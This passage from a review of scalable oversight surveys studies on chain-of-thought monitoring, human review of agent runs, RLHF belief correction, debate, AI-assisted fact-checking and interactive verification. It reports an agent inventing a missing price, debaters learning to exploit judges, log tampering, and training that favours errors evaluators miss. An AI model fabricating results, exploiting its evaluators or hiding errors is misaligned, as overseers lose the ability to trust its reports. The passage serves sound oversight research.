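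Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, also found that three other training methods generally made reasoning more informative, but showed that a common measure of this can overstate it. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of tasks normally and on 60% when the prompt contains a certain hint, and a monitor flags 60% of the cheats made with the hint present. If the hint caused half of those cheats, the monitor may have caught anywhere from a fifth to all of that half. The common measure gives the best case, 100%.

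The choice of measure can change a conclusion. After one of Fu's training methods, a model's score on one kind of task rose by 12.5 points under the generous measure and fell by 6.2 under the strict one. This doesn't undermine Yan and Hewitt's finding, because their monitor did badly even on the generous measure.

Together, these studies give good evidence that developers can change how much information a monitoring model gets from a chain of thought. They don't show that people can get the same information or would have time to read that much text.

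### Reviewing longer runs

The amount of work to review is growing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, report that the capabilities of public models are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR often describes a model by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length here means how long a skilled person would need, not how long the agent runs or a review would take.

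*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's figures and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the time horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 10 hours, for example, could mean anything from about 4 to 23 hours. The rate of growth was much less sensitive to such errors.

Tasks depend more on human reviewers when no test can check the answers, and the models did less well on some of these tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations that the models designed to be useful.

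The best direct evidence on how people review agents comes from much shorter jobs. In the study with the pizza order, Grunde-McLaughlin's team asked twelve employees of a large technology company to supervise three jobs at once. One job, finding out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ended in a wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts. In six of them, the agent made up a price for young visitors because it couldn't find the real one. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

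The researchers then compared three ways to summarize a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a citation view linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
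| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow but can hide a mistake in one of its steps. Someone can see that an agent visited the right website and still not notice that it copied the wrong price. But each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference between the summaries.

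Reviewing the plan before the agent starts could save time, since a plan is much shorter than a run. But Grunde-McLaughlin's team cite work by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. Users also changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw partial results. Someone watching a robot tries to identify a goal that is already fixed, but these users' standards for success changed during the run.

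Professional developers look for shortcuts too. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. One shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is reasonable when the tests are thorough, but the silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment passed every check that participants had to run.

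Long runs also give errors more time to spread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes how an agent can keep a mistaken result and reuse it in several later steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a run of 500 steps would have a more than 99% chance of containing at least one error. A reviewer who examined only the last few steps might find that each followed sensibly from the one before, even if all of them relied on a mistake made early in the run.

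Accuracy alone doesn't show how much checking an agent needs. The same paper cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%.

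## Can evaluators' errors be corrected, or their range widened, instead?

Limiting what an agent may do also rules out good behaviour, such as AlphaGo's move 37. Developers could instead correct evaluators' verdicts afterwards, using knowledge of what the evaluators misunderstood, or help evaluators understand the behaviour better in the first place.

### Working out what an evaluator meant

The evaluators who praised the robot hand when it hovered in front of the ball thought it had grasped the ball. Standard RLHF treats their praise as approval of the hovering. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating it as approval of the grasp they thought they saw, which correctly implies that people value grasping.

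The method describes behaviour by its features, such as "the ball is grasped" or "the program has a security hole". Let λᵢ(τ) be the strength of feature i in what really happened, bᵢ(τ) the strength that the evaluator believes it has, and Rᵢ how much the evaluator values it. The true value of a trajectory and the evaluator's score are then

G(τ) = Σ λᵢ(τ) · Rᵢ and G_obs(τ) = Σ bᵢ(τ) · Rᵢ.

Developers see only the scores. If they also know the beliefs, they can try to solve the second equation for the values Rᵢ and put those into the first.

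In a simplified version of one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator values a working program at 4 and a security hole at −6, but the developers don't know these values.

| Program | What is true | What the evaluator believes | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works | 4 | 4 |
| B | Works, has a hole | Works | 4 | −2 |
| C | Works, has a hole | Works, has a hole | −2 | −2 |

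The method fails with only A and B. The scores show that a working program is worth 4, but they contain no information about security holes, because the evaluator never thought there was one. A reward that favours holes would fit the scores just as well as one that penalizes them. Standard RLHF would do no better, because it would treat B's score as if the evaluator had seen the hole and didn't mind it.

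Adding C solves the problem. Its score of −2 must be 4 plus the value of a hole, so a hole is worth −6. The developers can now correct B's score from 4 to −2, even though the evaluator still hasn't noticed anything wrong with B. C would be just as useful if the evaluator only thought it had a hole, because the calculation uses the evaluator's belief.

In general, the scores determine the true values if the feature strengths of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of feature strengths that the evaluator believed in at some point. Prior knowledge can make up for some missing beliefs. For example, if the developers already knew that the evaluator dislikes holes exactly as much as crashes, a rated crash could replace C.

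### Does this work for behaviour nobody has seen?

The condition can hold for a new combination of familiar features if their values add up, since the developers can then calculate the total without showing anyone the combination. But two medicines may each be safe alone and dangerous together. Such a combination needs a feature of its own, and for the condition to hold, an evaluator must at some point have believed that feature was present.

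A new kind of failure is harder to handle. If an agent tampers with its logs in a way that no evaluator has imagined, the developers are back in the position they were in before program C. Lang and Forré state that, for each possible bad feature, evaluators must sometimes believe it is present. Developers could supply this belief by describing a failure to evaluators and asking how bad it would be. Nobody would have to detect the failure, but somebody would still have to think of it first.

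Mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs also cause mistakes about the evaluator's values. Suppose the evaluator was only half sure that C had a hole and gave C a score of 1. Developers who assumed the evaluator was certain would conclude that a hole is worth −3, half the true penalty.

Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of a capable AI model as the features, since they don't expect anyone to list features and beliefs by hand. To estimate what people believe, developers could show that model only what the evaluators saw, prompt it to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version. Restricting what the model sees suits the robot hand, where people lacked information rather than skill. The other two options are more speculative, because a weaker model may have different blind spots from a person.

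The model would also have to recognize what is true. A more capable model should do this better, but it may be no better at simulating the beliefs of people who know less. The paper is purely theoretical, so we don't know how well this works with real evaluators.

### One adviser or two

Developers can instead help people judge better, by showing them representative runs of the agent or having a translator model rewrite its work. Saunders and colleagues found that AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws. But an AI adviser can be wrong. Debate is meant to address this by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers and expose each other's errors, while a person decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for a randomly chosen answer, which is wrong about half the time.

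In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of those views. Copies of GPT-4o with access to sources advised the participants, who could question them over three rounds.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to debate less familiar topics in science and technology. About half of their participants started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

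| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The single adviser had a small average effect because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. When Rahman's participants started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 74.7% ended up right. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49.3% were still right at the end.

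Carro's result for debate is weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to a rise from 38 to 53 right answers among 92 people. The first figure is below what guessing would give, so a debate that merely made people less sure would also have raised it. The second figure is not clearly better than guessing.

Combining several people's judgments helped more. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. With weaker AI models as judges, debate had mixed results and sometimes lowered accuracy.

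Neither experiment trained the debaters to win. Rewarding them for persuading people could lead them to use arguments that people misjudge. Carro and colleagues cite mixed evidence from training with AI judges. Debate training reduced reward hacking in one experiment, but in another the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### When the AI is usually right

A useful model is right much more than half the time, and its evaluators know this. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore used a model that was right on 75% of the questions, and they told participants that it was usually right. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

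In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better still by accepting the model's answers. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong.

The second study gave people more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. All of them saw the AI's answer, and half also received an AI-written list of points to investigate. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. In the first of two waves, the list significantly lowered accuracy, from 74% to 72%. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to help. A separate group of ten people who saw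 no AI answers also scored 73%.

Doing research also made people more confident in the AI's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who found support for one of the AI's claims became surer of its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion followed from that claim. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A newer model might suggest better points to investigate, but it would also be right more often, which would give people more reason to trust it when it is wrong.

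Given these results, any kind of help has to pass a harder test, which is to make people more accurate than they would be if they just accepted the model's answer.

### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind passed a version of this test in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their AI checker searched the web and produced 50 verdicts on each sentence. The most common verdict was its answer, and the share of verdicts matching it was its confidence.

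The checker was more accurate than people overall. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. The researchers therefore let people judge those sentences.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people deciding the unsure cases | 89.3% |
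| The same, with people seeing evidence that the AI had found | 91.3% |

The information people saw made a large difference. When the display included the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But as people gained practice, even this evidence stopped helping, and displays that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. A developer would have to keep testing which kinds of help still work.

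The arrangement also depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. The figures imply that about 125 of its errors were in sentences it decided without human review. The reference verdicts came from careful human raters, so the experiment couldn't detect errors that those raters would also miss.

### Questioning a model before accepting its answer

An evaluator could also question the model and accept its claim only if the claim passes enough checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when this is reliable. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. The evaluator must carry out each check correctly with a known probability, and must be able to finish enough checks before getting tired. If the claim is true, the model must also give adequate answers.

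Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that they do carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes the check with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check. They accept it once the product of these limits over all the passed checks is no higher than their target, say 5%. The paper proves that the chance of accepting a false claim then stays within the target, even if the model adapts its replies to the questions. To find the minimum probability that a true claim is accepted, multiply c by the chance of an adequate answer for each check, then multiply the results together.

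Suppose someone wants to check that a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers (matrices) correctly. A well-known random test catches a wrong result at least half the time, so q = 0.5. If the person carries out 99% of tests correctly, running the test five times limits the chance of accepting a wrong result to 3.3%, and a correct result is accepted at least 95% of the time, assuming adequate answers. If they carry out only 90% correctly, they need six runs to get the chance of accepting a wrong result at least that low, and a correct result may be accepted as little as 53% of the time.

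Random checks are much less useful when an error is easy to miss. If a conference schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements, a random check finds the problem one time in 50, so even a person who never made a mistake would need 149 checks to reach the 5% target. Checking all 50 requirements once would be quicker.

For a legal memo or a business plan, nobody knows the chance that a question will expose an error. The paper allows evaluators to use clarifying questions to decide where to look, but doesn't count the answers as evidence. Recchia and colleagues give some reason for this caution. In data from an earlier experiment, people who had longer conversations with a model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. The paper's simulations used language models in both roles, so we have no measurements of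 how reliably people carry out such checks.

### How the three strategies compare

| | Restricting behaviour | Correcting judgments | Widening the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers need to know | Which behaviour people judge well, or which reference policy to trust | What really happened and what evaluators believed | Which help makes these evaluators more accurate on this work |
| Cost | Loses good behaviour beyond the limit | Little lost performance, but a great deal of modelling | Little lost performance, but more time per judgment |
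| Typical failure | Allows familiar errors that people miss | Gets values wrong when the model of beliefs is wrong or a feature never came up | People trust bad help, or the help misses the error too |

Correcting evaluators' errors helps most when behaviour is strange but good. The commentators disliked AlphaGo's move 37 because they thought it was weak. A developer who knew this, and knew the move was actually strong, could conclude that they would have liked it if they had known it was strong.

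A developer who knows enough to correct an evaluator's error can often just tell the evaluator about it. If an AI system can recognize a security hole that the evaluator missed, pointing it out is simpler than modelling the evaluator's ignorance and adjusting the score. It also lets the evaluator disagree. Adjusting the score makes more sense for old judgments, or when the explanation would take too long.

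### Errors that the help doesn't expose

Helping evaluators reduces the number of errors they miss, but training can still favour the ones that remain. In the earlier example of a model that gives correct answers, obvious errors and hidden errors, suppose that help makes four-fifths of the hidden errors obvious and leaves the rest hidden.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate before training | 26% | 13% |
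| False-positive rate after two rounds | 86% | 72% |
| Errors as a share of all answers after two rounds | 17% | 5% |

The help is worth having because it removes most of the errors from the final model. But the evaluators still miss 72% of the errors that remain, while a developer who tested them only before training would expect them to miss 13%. The same selection can also produce deceptive inflation.

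A limit on behaviour can therefore still be useful when evaluators have good help, and each makes the other more effective. Suppose 1 in 100 of the reference policy's runs fall outside the range that evaluators can judge without help, and 1 in 1,000 fall outside the range they can judge with it. If a cap stops training from making any run more than ten times as likely, at most 10% of the trained policy's runs fall outside the range without help, and at most 1% with it. If evaluators misjudge 5% of runs inside the range, their overall error rate is at most 14.5% without help and about 6% with it, but neither limit is guaranteed without the cap.
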